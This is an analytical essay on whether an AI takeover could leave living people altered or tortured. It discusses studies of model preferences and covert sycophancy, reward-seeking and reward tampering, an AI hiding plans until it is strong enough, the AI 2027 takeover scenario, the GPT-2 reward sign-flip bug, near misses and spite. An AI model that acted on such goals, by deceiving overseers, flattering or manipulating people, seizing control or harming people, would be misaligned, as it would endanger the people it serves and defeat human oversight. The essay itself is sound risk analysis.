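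Researchers can also study a model's goals by offering it choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and tested whether the answers fitted a single utility function. To fit one, a model that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. They found that more capable models had more coherent preferences, which they describe as emergent value systems.

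Some outcomes concerned human welfare, such as a 10% fall in global poverty, while others were odd, such as receiving a kayak. If models have coherent preferences about what happens to people, step R becomes more plausible. But the models never faced the consequences of their choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that people's stated preferences often differ from what they do, and that the same could be true of AIs. They also cite earlier work that found a substantial gap between the values models state and the actions they take.

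Their own experiments gave 20 models pairs of tasks and made each model carry out the one it chose. In one experiment the tasks were questions to answer, mostly from the website Quora. The researchers estimated how much each feature of a question affected its appeal, using the Elo scale that rates chess players. A high chance that an honest answer would be unwelcome cost a question 310 points. If two questions were otherwise alike, a model would choose the unwelcome one with probability

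1 / (1 + 10^(310/400)) ≈ 0.14

or about one time in seven. A high risk of causing harm cost 120 points, which corresponds to about one time in three. The models also preferred questions whose writers sounded distressed.

The researchers call the first result covert sycophancy, because a model that avoids an awkward question doesn't need to flatter anyone. The result is also a rough check for sadism that doesn't require asking a model to play a villain. A model that liked upsetting people should have been eager to tell them unwelcome truths, but all 20 models avoided doing so.

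Some of the strongest preferences had little to do with people's feelings, though. The models especially liked questions that let them write what they tend to write when they can choose any subject, and they almost always preferred these to questions from real people. They also tended to avoid work related to real estate, and *AI Revealed Preferences* finds no obvious explanation for this in their training. This mildly supports Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect training to leave AIs with strange tastes nobody intended.

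Choosing which question to answer is very different from having plans for the world. But it is better evidence of a model's goals than an opinion about poverty, because the model has to act on its choice. It suggests that a model can care about how people react and also have stronger preferences about other things.

### How far these results support a goal about people

Unintended behaviour in today's chatbots often concerns people, and it is more often aimed at winning approval than at doing harm. Models flatter people even though developers now try to prevent it. Hostility has mostly appeared after researchers trained a model on bad behaviour or interfered with its internal activity, and even then many models have not shown it.

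Some of this pattern comes from which systems researchers have studied. Almost any misbehavior by a chatbot involves the person it is talking to, but the agents that played games and the models that cheated at programming developed aims that mostly didn't involve people. An AI capable of taking over would probably have spent much of its training on long technical tasks, so the programming results may be a better guide to its goals than the flattery results.

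In CoinRun, running right and collecting the coin led to the same result until researchers moved the coin. Users' feelings, approval and ratings also nearly always go together, so existing tests can't reliably show which of them a flattering model has learned to pursue. An AI with complete power after a takeover could produce one without the others, but none of the models in these experiments had anything like that power.

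## Whether a goal about people would keep them alive and alter their brains

If training leaves an AI with the goal "people approve of what I do" and that AI takes over, then R holds, but it is much less clear that the AI would keep existing people alive (K) or alter their brains (M). An AI with complete power could get approval in several ways, and most of them don't require anyone now alive.

### Five sources of approval

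The AI could leave people free and earn their approval, which may be easier than it sounds. In AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a superintelligence called Agent-5 wins over the public with extremely good advice. It manages mass unemployment so skilfully that people are happy for machines to replace them, and even those who distrust it often mellow after long conversations. Agent-5 does this by ordinary persuasion, without altering anyone's brain, but the people it persuades don't realise that they are losing control. After an open takeover, some people would presumably never approve, however well the AI treated them, and those who did approve could change their minds.

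Altering living people would solve both problems. Drugs or surgery might turn even the most stubborn critic into a permanent admirer, after which the AI would only have to provide food and shelter. A cruder method is to force people to say the right things, as the chatbot Mink does in the version of Yudkowsky and Soares's story where it keeps people in cages. Mink leaves its captives' brains alone, so this would count as a very unpleasant form of irrelevance. Forced speech would also satisfy only an AI that cared about what people said and not what they thought.

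A third possibility is to breed or build creatures that approve. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains why an AI might do this, using the example of an AI that loves symmetry. Even if its odd idea of symmetry ranked humans very highly, the people now alive would not be the most symmetrical humans possible. The AI could do better by cloning the most symmetrical person or engineering new ones, and it would probably keep them in farms to save space. Similarly, farmers bred chickens to lay faster and grow more meat, and some modern chickens have breasts so large that they cannot walk. Several companies are now trying to replace cows altogether by making beef without them.

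The same reasoning applies to approval. Human brains do many things besides approving of AIs, and all of them use energy. A creature designed to approve of AIs could do without most of these abilities, and it would never have known a world it preferred.

Crude simulations would need even fewer resources. If the AI counted a program as a person, it could meet its goal with endless praise from a program that had no inner life.

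The substitute that takes the fewest resources is probably the number in Cotra's data centre, which the AI could set as high as possible and then guard. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, distinguishes an AI that wants reward from one that wants to act in ways that training would have rewarded. Only an AI that wanted the reward itself would gain by editing the number.

Training may favour a reward-seeking AI for the reasons given earlier, but Kokotajlo points out that few people are obsessed with their own reward. The closest cases are drug addicts and people who put their own happiness above everything else. Developers might also catch a reward-seeking AI by offering it a reward for something it obviously shouldn't do. Kokotajlo and two co-authors guessed how likely reward was to feature prominently in the goals of an AI able to do a research engineer's job. Their answers were 50%,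 5% and 20%.

| Source of approval | Does the AI need people now alive? | Does it alter their brains? | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free people | Yes | No | Irrelevance |
| Altered people | Yes | Yes | Forced contentment |
| Bred or built creatures | A few at most, to breed from | It designs the creatures' brains instead | Extinction or irrelevance |
| Crude simulations | No | No | Extinction or irrelevance |
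| A number in a register | No | No | Extinction or irrelevance |

Both K and M succeed only if the AI chooses altered people. Neural torture would therefore be possible under this goal only if the AI rejected three substitutes that need fewer resources.

### Why strong optimisation favours substitutes

An AI that has taken over can choose among all of these options, whereas a chatbot in training has few of them because it can please a user only through what it writes.

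The best-known illustration comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, excerpted in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, having a delightful personality and making money. The sponsor grows more satisfied as the AI becomes more capable, until the AI works out that it could achieve its goal more fully and reliably by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. If it isn't yet strong enough to get away with this, it may hide the idea until it is.

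Bostrom calls this kind of outcome perverse instantiation, and adding a condition to the goal does not necessarily prevent it. An article from IEET, a technology ethics think tank, describes his examples. An AI told to make people smile paralyses their faces into a smile. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. An AI told to make people happy puts electrodes in their pleasure centres and leaves them in a permanent "bliss loop".

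All these AIs follow the same simple rule. Let A be the set of options that would satisfy the goal and that the AI is able to carry out. An AI that wants to spend as little as possible then picks

the option x in A with the lowest cost(x)

As the AI becomes more capable, it adds options to A. This can reduce the resources needed for the least demanding option but can't increase them. That option is also less likely to be something the developers had in mind when the AI has a million options than when it has ten. An AI that wants as much approval as possible from a fixed amount of resources also has an incentive to choose less demanding options, since it can then get more approval.

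The rule also implies that an AI won't choose a substitute that doesn't satisfy its goal, however easy the substitute is to get. Parents who want their children to be safe would not usually take a pill that made them falsely believe their children were safe, even if the pill cost much less than a good school. Similarly, an AI that cared about the approval of real people would have no use for a program that praised it. So we shouldn't assume that every AI with a goal about approval would end up guarding a number.

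An AI will keep people alive and alter their brains only if its goal requires approval from living people but allows any means of getting it. If the goal restricts neither who approves nor how their approval is obtained, the AI can use creatures or programs instead of people. If the goal restricts both, the AI has to earn people's approval, or at least refrain from tampering with their brains to get it.

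Bostrom's examples have the required combination. Their goals refer to the sponsor or "us" and leave open how the happiness must come about, so the examples end with electrodes rather than simulations. They show clearly what an AI with such a goal would do, but they are weaker evidence that an AI would have one. Developers don't give a modern model its final goal by writing a sentence that it then takes literally. A model trained on human writing knows that a person who asks for a smile doesn't want a paralysed face, although knowing this doesn't guarantee that it will care.

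### What would tie the goal to people now alive

A goal about particular individuals would rule out most substitutes, but it might protect very few people. Bostrom's AI needs only the sponsor, and it could kill everyone else without making its goal any harder to achieve. An AI attached to its regular users, or to the company that built it, would also have no reason to keep the rest of humanity alive.

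Training an AI on approval gives little reason to expect it to become attached to particular people. Raters change, a chatbot talks to millions of users, and the reward for an answer doesn't depend on which rater the reward model is imitating. This should make a goal about approval in general more likely, especially when another AI judges the answers. A model that remembered a particular user for years might be an exception.

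The outcome also depends on how the AI adds up approval. If it wants as much approval as possible, people now alive are almost irrelevant, because they could supply only a negligible share of the approval available from all the minds that a single star might support. Keeping them alive would take a similarly small share of its resources, but the AI could get more approval by using those resources for something else.

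If the AI wants the highest possible share of people to approve, it may have a reason to kill. Suppose that 2 billion of the world's 8 billion people approve of it:

2 billion / 8 billion = 25%

The AI could raise the share to 100% by winning over the other 6 billion people or by killing them. It has a reason to keep everyone alive only if it wants each person now alive to approve, which is a much more specific goal than wanting approval in general.

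An AI that took over might need years to design satisfactory replacements for people, so if it were in a hurry, it might alter living people first and replace them later. This period might be short, because an AI that could reliably rewrite eight billion adult brains could probably also build creatures that approve of it before long. At the start, drugs and propaganda would be easier to use than brain rewriting.

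This makes K fairly unlikely given R, at least for goals about approval. M is much more likely given K. An AI that keeps people alive for their approval has a reason to alter the brains of those who withhold it, unless the approval others freely give is enough or its goal excludes approval obtained by tampering.

### Creatures, rewired people and simulated praise

AI 2027 has two endings. In the one where companies keep racing, an AI called Consensus-1 spends three months building factories and solar panels around people, then decides that they are too much of an impediment. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and hunts the survivors with drones. By 2035 humans have been replaced by bioengineered human-like creatures, which are to humans what corgis are to wolves. These creatures sit in office-like surroundings all day, reading about what the AIs are doing and excitedly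 approving of it.

The creatures exist because they satisfy some of the drives of Agent-4, an earlier AI whose interests Consensus-1 serves. The scenario doesn't explain exactly where the drive for approval came from, but its account of training suggests that a model might begin impressing and flattering people because doing so is useful for many tasks, and end up valuing it for its own sake. Agent-4 could then keep a drive to impress somebody without caring about the people it had once needed to impress.

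The AI could reasonably have kept some humans and altered them instead of making new ones, but this would have saved little effort for an AI that was about to fill the solar system with machines. The AI also loses little information by killing people, because its robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or revival. According to a footnote in AI 2027, arguably only a few people really died. If the AI revived the copies, it could alter them as easily as living brains, so the deaths in this ending don't entirely rule out something like neural torture later.

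The authors chose this outcome partly because a scenario has to be specific. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland recalls giving the goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The approving creatures are one detail within those goals, so they should be even less likely.

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt more directly considers AIs with strong preferences about existing people. He estimates that, given a takeover, there is perhaps an 8% chance that such active motives cause many deaths and a 4% chance that they cause extinction. He counts people as dead if an AI has drastically rewired them without consent, so these figures cover forced contentment as well as ordinary killing. They also cover AIs that harm people to carry out threats. He gives no separate figure for rewiring, but if his estimates are right, the chance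 that an AI does it to most of humanity should be no more than about 8%, and probably much less.

Greenblatt accepts that training could produce such preferences, since people are so prominent in it. He keeps the figures low because he thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would probably endorse something less specific than the condition of the humans who happen to be alive. For example, an AI that began by wanting its users' approval might decide that it really valued approval from any intelligent mind. It would then have no particular reason to use people.

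This is a good reason to lower the estimate, but not a decisive one. People can reflect for decades on why they love their own children, and very few conclude that a similar child could replace them. Reflection could also remove the people from a goal but leave the strangest part of it intact. Agent-4 starts out unsure which of its preferences are real goals and which are only urges, and its eventual utopia still includes an audience.

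The commenter on the notes who imagined simulated humans praising the AI is much more confident that living people would play no part. They suggest that if an AI took over with some human-related goal intact, the result would be simulated praise 99% of the time, though they say they made the number up. Taken literally, that figure would put K at 1% or less given R. This seems too low, because it requires nearly all such AIs to treat very crude imitations as people. A program that only says "amazing work" might well not meet the goal of a model that has learned a detailed concept of a person. Newly built creatures might still meet it, though, and then living people would be no better off.

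### Approval, craving and pleasure

The neuroscience of reward gives several reasons to doubt that people would be happy if an AI kept them and altered them to approve. In his example of the sponsor, Bostrom supposes that stimulating the brain's "pleasure centres" would produce delight, an idea that goes back to an experiment James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. They let rats press a lever to send an electrical current into their own brains. The Next Web (2021) reports that the rats pressed it 1,920 times an hour, about once every two seconds, and ignored all their other needs. Olds and others soon announced that they had discovered the brain's centres of pleasure.

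But pressing a lever shows only that a rat wants the current, not that it enjoys it. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson separated wanting from enjoying by watching rats' faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. When Berridge and Robinson destroyed almost all the dopamine in rats' brains, the rats stopped eating and would have starved without help. They still licked their lips when the researchers put sugar in their mouths, so they apparently liked food they no longer wanted.

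Wanting can also increase without liking. Berridge and another colleague found that electrical stimulation could make rats eat eagerly without showing more signs of enjoying the food. Berridge and Robinson argue that people with an addiction may likewise crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less. On this view, Olds and Milner's rats may have felt an intense craving with little or no pleasure.

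People can describe what brain stimulation feels like, but there is little such evidence. In the 1960s the psychiatrist Robert Heath let patients with implanted electrodes press buttons to stimulate their own reward centres. According to The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies*, two patients, B-10 and B-12, reported extreme pleasure and an overwhelming compulsion to repeat it. Heath's results deserve some suspicion, because the article calls the experiments questionable and other scientists failed to replicate another of his claims, that transfusing blood from people with schizophrenia could induce its symptoms in others.

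Heath's description of B-10 also complicates the idea that people press for pleasure. The button B-10 used most often made him irritable, but he said he kept pressing it because it seemed about to bring back a memory he could never quite grasp.

A superintelligence would presumably understand these distinctions better than we do. If its goal were for people to feel pleasure, it would have good reason to find the circuits that produce pleasure and not just craving. But it might have learned to value something else that usually accompanied pleasure in training, and pursuing that could leave people unhappy. An AI that valued praise could take control of people's speech, and one that valued their eagerness to use it again could intensify their craving. If it valued sincere approval, it might have to change what people believed or cared about, but it still wouldn't need to make them feel good,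 since people can approve of things that hurt, as patients often do with operations.

Making people report happiness would be no safer as a goal. An AI might change how people answered questions about their feelings without changing the feelings. To an observer, they could look exactly like happy people.

None of this gives the AI a reason to cause pain. People normally resent whoever inflicts pain on them, so an AI that wanted approval would usually find it easier to prevent pain than to win approval despite it. A goal about approval leads much more directly to forced contentment than to neural torture. Torture would need another cause, such as an error that turned a goal about happiness into one that produced suffering.

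An AI that tried to force people to be content could still make them miserable. In 1986 the neurologist Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode to relieve chronic pain. She came to use it throughout the day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, then soon demanded it back. An AI that judged her satisfaction by how often she used the device would have rated it very high.

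## What would make the result suffering instead of pleasure

An AI that alters people so that they approve of it has little reason to hurt them, so the last step in the chain, S, needs a separate cause. An error could reverse the AI's goal, so that it minimised what its developers wanted it to maximise. The AI could get human values mostly right but cause suffering through the part it got wrong, which writers on the subject call a near miss. It could also want people to suffer, out of something like spite.

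### The reversed sign in GPT-2's training

A sign flip has already happened to a language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attempt at OpenAI to train GPT-2 on human ratings. In one task, the model had to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. Contractors chose the best of four continuations, and the researchers used these choices for RLHF, with the usual penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

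While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training pushed the model towards the lowest possible ratings while keeping its English natural. The instructions had told contractors to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when it was continuing an innocent passage.

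The researchers were asleep and found the problem only after training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the result as "maximally bad output" and suggests a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which would have let any contractor halt the training.

The formula for RLHF given earlier, average r − β × KL, shows why the penalty mattered so much. If the whole expression changes sign, the model earns reward for moving as far as it can from ordinary English, and it ends up writing gibberish. The second reversal apparently undid this, because the model behaved as if it were maximising

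−(average r) − β × KL

For the normal version, Ziegler and colleagues give the best possible policy, which multiplies the original probability of each text by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Reversing the reward turns this into

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(−r/β)

Here is what that does with invented figures and β set at 0.25:

| Continuation | Original chance | Score | Chance after reversed training |
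|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 90% | 1 | 0.01% |
| Gloomy | 9.9% | −1 | 3% |
| Offensive | 0.1% | −3 | 97% |

Text that the model used to write once in a thousand attempts becomes almost all of its output. Gibberish with the same score of −3 would still practically never appear if the original model had a one in 10^20 chance of writing it.

The output was maximally bad only by the standard of the ratings, though. Raters scored explicit text lowest because their instructions singled it out, and hardly anyone would call it the worst thing an AI could produce. A reversed goal leads to torture only if the original goal ranks torture lowest.

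### What a reversed goal would aim for

Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering on his website Reducing Suffering, describes the extreme case, which he calls SignFlip. In it, an AI contains a perfect representation of human values until a cosmic ray strikes its memory and reverses their sign. The AI then fills every galaxy it can reach with torment, death and whatever else people consider evil, which is by definition the worst possible outcome by human standards.

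Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic, but he points out that people make similar mistakes. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about an email warning that hackers had tried to get into Podesta's account. One of them replied that it was "a legitimate email". He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The mistake gave the real hackers access, whereas a reply of pure gibberish would have done no harm.

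Most goals that an AI might plausibly have are much cruder than a perfect copy of human values, and reversing them gives different results:

| Goal before the error | What the reversed goal favours | Likely outcome for people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| As many happy people as possible | No happy people | Extinction |
| As much happiness as possible, minus any suffering | As much suffering as possible | Probably extinction, with the suffering in new minds |
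| High scores from a reward model | Whatever raters marked down most | Unclear |
| A good life for each person now alive | A terrible life for each person now alive | Neural torture |

An AI could fully achieve the first goal by killing everyone, because the quantity it minimizes can't fall below zero. Tomasik similarly suggests, half jokingly, that the only good argument for valuing happiness alone and ignoring suffering is that reversing this value would not produce torture. The second goal would be catastrophic, but, as already discussed for approval, an AI with that goal could get more suffering from minds built for the purpose than from living people. Living people are at serious risk of torture mainly if the original goal was about them in particular, which is most likely when the developers have nearly succeeded.

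### How likely a reversed goal is

In 2020 the pseudonymous user Anirandis asked on the forum LessWrong whether the GPT-2 bug meant that a much more powerful AI could fail in the same way. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people would turn the system off, because it would not learn fast enough to stop them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on AI 2027, said this lowered his probability by about a factor of ten. He guessed in retrospect that he had gone from around 1 in 3,000 to around 1 in 30,000. He said the starting figure could be off by a factor of ten either way, so the new one is at least as uncertain.

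Shah's figure was under one in a million, but it can't be compared directly with Kokotajlo's because the two are for different events. Kokotajlo's is the overall chance that a bug of this kind leads to a catastrophe worse than extinction, so it includes the chances that the bug occurs, that nobody catches it in time and that the AI gains enough power to act on it. Shah's is the chance that, once the bug has occurred in an AI that began its training knowing nothing, the AI kills everyone before anybody notices. It doesn't cover torture, and he said he stopped at one in a million mostly because he distrusts even smaller probabilities.

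Accounting for this doesn't remove their disagreement. Even if the bug were certain to occur, Shah's figure would imply a risk below one in a million, whereas the bottom of Kokotajlo's range is about 1 in 300,000. Kokotajlo's figure also isn't conditional on takeover. Someone who accepted it and thought there was a 20% chance of takeover should put the chance of this catastrophe at 1 in 6,000 if a takeover happens.

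Kokotajlo didn't go lower mainly because such an error had already happened to an important system at a major AI company. He expected people to be more careful in future, but thought this would reduce the probability by only a factor of ten or so. He also worried that an important AI might learn faster than expected or that the people in charge might be grossly negligent. Shah agreed that the bug would happen again but didn't expect it to have much effect on the world. Both men thought somebody would probably catch it in time.

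Shah limited his figure to an AI that starts as a blank slate. He accepted that a sign error would be more dangerous if developers inserted a goal, written as a program, into an AI that already knew a great deal about the world and interpreted the goal literally, but he seriously doubted that anyone would build AI this way. Modern chatbots fit neither description, and neither did GPT-2, because they learn an enormous amount from text before developers train them with rewards. So it is no longer safe to assume that an AI with a reversed reward would be too ignorant to deceive anyone.

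But a better argument for Shah's conclusion doesn't depend on ignorance. Reversed training rewards behaviour that scores badly. A chatbot that hid the fault by being polite and useful would score well, so training would push it away from that behaviour. On programming tasks, it would get the most reward by failing every test. The fault would therefore become more obvious as training went on, and a company that checked the output even once a day should notice it.

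This argument doesn't cover errors after training. Anirandis came to worry more about these, partly because of an example from gwern. In it, a programmer changes what a yes-or-no setting in a database means but doesn't update every program that reads it, and an AI that is still learning on the job starts working towards the worst result instead of the best. Such an AI would already be highly capable, and fewer people might be watching it. Others in the discussion added that organisations with careful staff and automated tests still have disasters, because each safeguard sometimes fails. But a capable AI with a settled goal would have good reason to prevent that goal from being reversed.

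The objection that everything else must work almost perfectly is harder to answer. The AI has to accurately represent what people value, or its reversed goal will be as arbitrary as GPT-2's. The error also has to affect the goal itself. Another LessWrong user pointed out that AI systems contain many other signs that could be wrong. For example, some systems get extra reward for trying new strategies, and reversing that reward would probably produce an AI that never tried anything new. Most such errors would leave the AI useless or give it a strange goal unrelated to suffering.

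### Near misses

A near miss is an attempt to align an AI that almost succeeds, and it can cause suffering even if the AI's goal isn't reversed. Tomasik's second example, MisconfiguredMinds, is one he considers slightly more realistic than SignFlip. In it, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. The AI's concept of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates slightly abnormal brains that suffer from severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia.

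Tomasik thinks the same resources would produce vastly less suffering than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause any. For people now alive, the equivalent would be a botched attempt to force contentment on them, much like the electrode that relieved one patient's pain but took over her life. Some results would be bad enough to count as neural torture, but many would be closer to a chronic illness.

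The suffering would last only if the AI misunderstood happiness or didn't care about happiness itself. An AI that wanted people to be happy and could see that they were miserable would try something else. But if it only wanted their brains to show a pattern of activity that usually goes with happiness, it would have no reason to change anything.

Tomasik also compares the way this risk depends on the amount of alignment research to the Laffer curve, which economists use to argue that a tax raises no money at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most at some rate in between. If nobody tries to align AI, the result is something like an AI that makes paperclips, and near misses hardly ever happen. If alignment is perfect, they don't happen at all. The risk is greatest somewhere in between, and nobody knows whether current research is approaching that point or has passed it.

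The curve looks different if we consider only cases where AI takes over. Suppose that better research cuts the chance of takeover from 50% to 10%, and the chance of a takeover by a near-miss AI from 1% to 0.5%. Near misses are then half as likely overall, but they make up 5% of takeovers instead of 2%, because the research prevented most of the other kinds. Someone who looked only at that share could wrongly conclude that the research had made people less safe.

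Tomasik uses a rough calculation to show how trying to prevent suffering could backfire. Let 1 stand for the most suffering that could possibly exist, and suppose that the future will contain 10^−6 of that amount by default. Teaching an AI to care about suffering can prevent 10^−6 at most. If there is a probability p that a sign flip turns this concern into its opposite, the expected harm is about p × 1. The attempt then does more harm than good if

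p > 10^−6

This threshold is the probability of a sign flip above which concern about suffering would be harmful on average, not an estimate of how likely a sign flip is. Tomasik made up the default amount to illustrate the point. Kokotajlo's 1 in 30,000 is about 33 times the threshold, but if the default amount were 10^−4, the threshold would also be 10^−4, which is higher than 1 in 30,000. Tomasik has no settled view on whether the argument holds in practice. He suspects that concern for suffering does a good deal of good, at least among people who can research questions like this one, but he is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AI.

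He also doubts that near misses would cause more suffering overall than other AI outcomes. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might share enough human values to avoid the worst kinds of agony, whereas a paperclip maximiser would have no objection to simulating people or animals in unbearable pain if that were useful. Some near-miss AIs might misunderstand what makes a mind conscious and create far fewer conscious minds than an aligned AI would. He is mainly concerned about the small group of near misses that resemble SignFlip, which could be bad enough to outweigh the rest even if they are very unlikely.

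A paperclip maximiser has no use for people now alive, whereas a near-miss AI might keep them because it cares about them, which would expose them to its mistakes.

### Keeping an AI's design away from the worst outcomes

If nearly correct values can be more dangerous than arbitrary ones, one response is to build AIs that don't contain a full description of what people value. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, proposes that an AI's design should be very different from any design that could produce a fate worse than death, which he calls a hyperexistential risk. An AI that accurately represents human values, V, violates this principle because changing a single sign would make it pursue −V. Such an AI is also more vulnerable to extortion, because anyone who wants to threaten it can look for whatever V ranks lowest.

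He considers an apparently easy remedy, which is to add a decoy, W, to the AI's goal:

U = V + W

Under W, the worst possible event is something harmless, such as the creation of a piece of paper with a particular string written on it. If an error reverses U, the AI covers the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail because the AI would realise that nobody would ever produce the paper if its goal didn't mention it, and so would leave W out of any successor it built. Choosing an event that would happen occasionally anyway might solve this problem, provided the AI spent only a little effort on preventing it.

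Another weakness, which Anirandis identified, is that the decoy works only if the error reverses the whole of U. If the error reverses only V, the AI pursues −V + W, and the decoy doesn't stop it from making people suffer.

Anirandis also quotes a proposal by the researcher Stuart Armstrong. Let U be a goal that takes values from 0 to 1, and let X be something trivial that the AI can set to either 1 or −1. The AI maximises X × U by setting X to 1 and making U as high as possible. If an error makes it minimise X × U instead, it sets X to −1 and still makes U as high as possible, because the lowest value X × U can reach is −1. This protects against a reversal of the overall goal, but not against an error inside U, for example in the part that determines whether pain is good or bad.

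Yudkowsky prefers not to give the AI the dangerous information at all. An early AI could carry out limited tasks and avoid any effect its operators had not approved. If it learned from examples, people could label both death and fates worse than death as "bad". Reversing its goal would then not make it aim for anything worse than extinction.

This would be hard to do with a modern language model. A network trained on human writing learns from detailed accounts of torture, and learns that people fear it more than death. Developers can avoid rewarding the model for making such distinctions, but they can't easily remove the knowledge. Emergent misalignment also suggests that training can bring out a villainous character without anybody reversing a sign. Yudkowsky's principle is still a useful warning about goals, but it offers much less protection here than it would for an AI whose developers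 had chosen its knowledge piece by piece.

### Spite

An AI that valued human suffering for its own sake wouldn't need a bug or a misunderstanding to choose suffering over pleasure. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a 2023 report by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton for the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines spite as a preference for frustrating what others want, held for its own sake and at least under some conditions. An AI could therefore be spiteful even if it wanted to hurt only those who had opposed it.

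Macé and colleagues suggest that an AI might become spiteful by learning from people who display spite in its training data, or because spite is useful in many situations. Human writing is full of revenge, and many readers approve when a villain gets what he deserves. A reputation for spite can be an advantage, since a threat is more believable from someone who would enjoy carrying it out. And in a contest with one winner, harming a rival is as good as helping oneself, so an AI trained on many such contests might come to value harming rivals.

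Their main concern is conflict between AIs. Macé and colleagues explain that a spiteful AI minds less when a conflict destroys resources on both sides, and gets more out of winning because its opponent is left with less. Suppose two AIs hold 50 units each, a war would destroy 20 units on each side, and the winner would take the remaining 60. An AI with a 70% chance of winning compares its options as follows:

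| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| Its own expected units | 50 | 42 |
| Its opponent's expected units | 50 | 18 |
| Value to an AI that cares only about its own units | 50 | 42 |
| Value to an AI that also subtracts half its opponent's units | 25 | 33 |

Unlike the first AI, the second goes to war. People could easily suffer in such a war if one side cared about them and the other hurt them to gain an advantage. The four steps don't include this use of suffering as a weapon.

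Spite towards people themselves would make all the later steps much more likely. A spiteful goal concerns human states, so R holds. The AI would have a reason to keep people alive, because the dead have no new wishes to frustrate. Controlling people's brains directly would also be an efficient way to hurt them. But wanting to frustrate people isn't quite the same as wanting them to be in pain. Most people want to live and want their children to have a future, so a spiteful AI might be satisfied with killing everyone. Captivity would also frustrate people without changing their brains.

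A common reply is that developers will never get close enough to alignment to build an AI with such a human motive. The essayist who estimated how likely AI successors are to have good qualities remembers Yudkowsky making this argument but could not find the remark. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky makes a similar but more general argument that most simple goals would lead an AI to rearrange the universe in a way that merely kills people, and that a fate worse than death is "a much smaller target". He adds that this seems true and that he hopes it is.

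An AI could acquire spite by imitating people, whereas this reply assumes that coming close to good values is the only way. The essayist's counterexample is Sydney, the early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became notorious in 2023 for threatening its users. Nobody was close to solving alignment when Microsoft released it. The model had learned from human writing how a resentful person talks, and something in the conversation or its training brought this out.

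Sydney shows that hostile behaviour is easy to produce, but not that the hostility was a goal, let alone one that would survive further training and a takeover. The evidence from newer models mostly suggests otherwise, since they tend to avoid upsetting people even when nothing forces them to. Yudkowsky is probably right that only a small fraction of possible goals are spiteful, but spite is also one of the few terrible goals that people have described in great detail.

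Developers can also test for spite and discourage it. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé and colleagues judge that reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm. The main danger is that other AIs might offer worse deals to an AI they didn't expect to retaliate. The researchers expect this effect to be fairly small, partly because the other AIs may not know enough about what shaped that AI's preferences.

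### How the severity and the coincidences compare

| Cause | What has to happen | How much people now alive would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Sign flip | Developers capture human values almost exactly, an error reverses them, and nobody stops the AI in time | As much as the AI can make them, for as long as it can |
| Near miss | The AI tries to make people happy or well but has a wrong idea of what this means | Anything from mild distress to agony, as a side effect |
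| Spite | The AI comes to value hurting people and keeps this goal as it gains power | Possibly extreme, but perhaps only for those it resents |

A near miss needs the fewest coincidences, because only the AI's idea of happiness has to be wrong. Almost any AI that altered human brains to pursue a crude idea of happiness could cause some misery. But a near miss is also the least likely of the three to produce anything as bad as neural torture, because the AI gains nothing from the pain and might remove it if it noticed.

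The sign-flip scenario requires by far the most assumptions. Developers would have to succeed at something nobody yet knows how to do, then make an elementary mistake and fail to notice its effects. The mistake is quite believable, since OpenAI made it in 2019, but the other steps are much less so.

The probability of spite is harder to estimate. Spite needs only one unusual goal, and given that goal, K, M and S become fairly likely together, so multiplying small independent probabilities for each step would greatly underestimate it. If people now alive ever suffered intensely for a long time because of an AI's own goals, spite seems a more likely cause than a reversed sign, though there is still very little evidence that an AI could hold such a goal for long.

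## Published probability estimates and what they imply together

Nobody seems to have published a probability for neural torture. Researchers and forecasters have estimated the probability of takeover, extinction and loosely defined catastrophes, and a few writers have judged how likely s-risks are without giving a figure. These estimates still help because neural torture can't be more likely than takeover, but most of them combine the different outcomes people could face afterwards.

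### Takeover and its death toll

Christiano gave one of the more detailed breakdowns in 2023. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Of this, 15 percentage points were for AI systems that people build, and the other 7 were for even smarter systems that those AIs might build later. He also saw a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete, with 11 points due to takeover and 9 to other causes, such as more destructive wars. His takeover figures imply that

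P(most people die given takeover) = 0.11 / 0.22 = 50%

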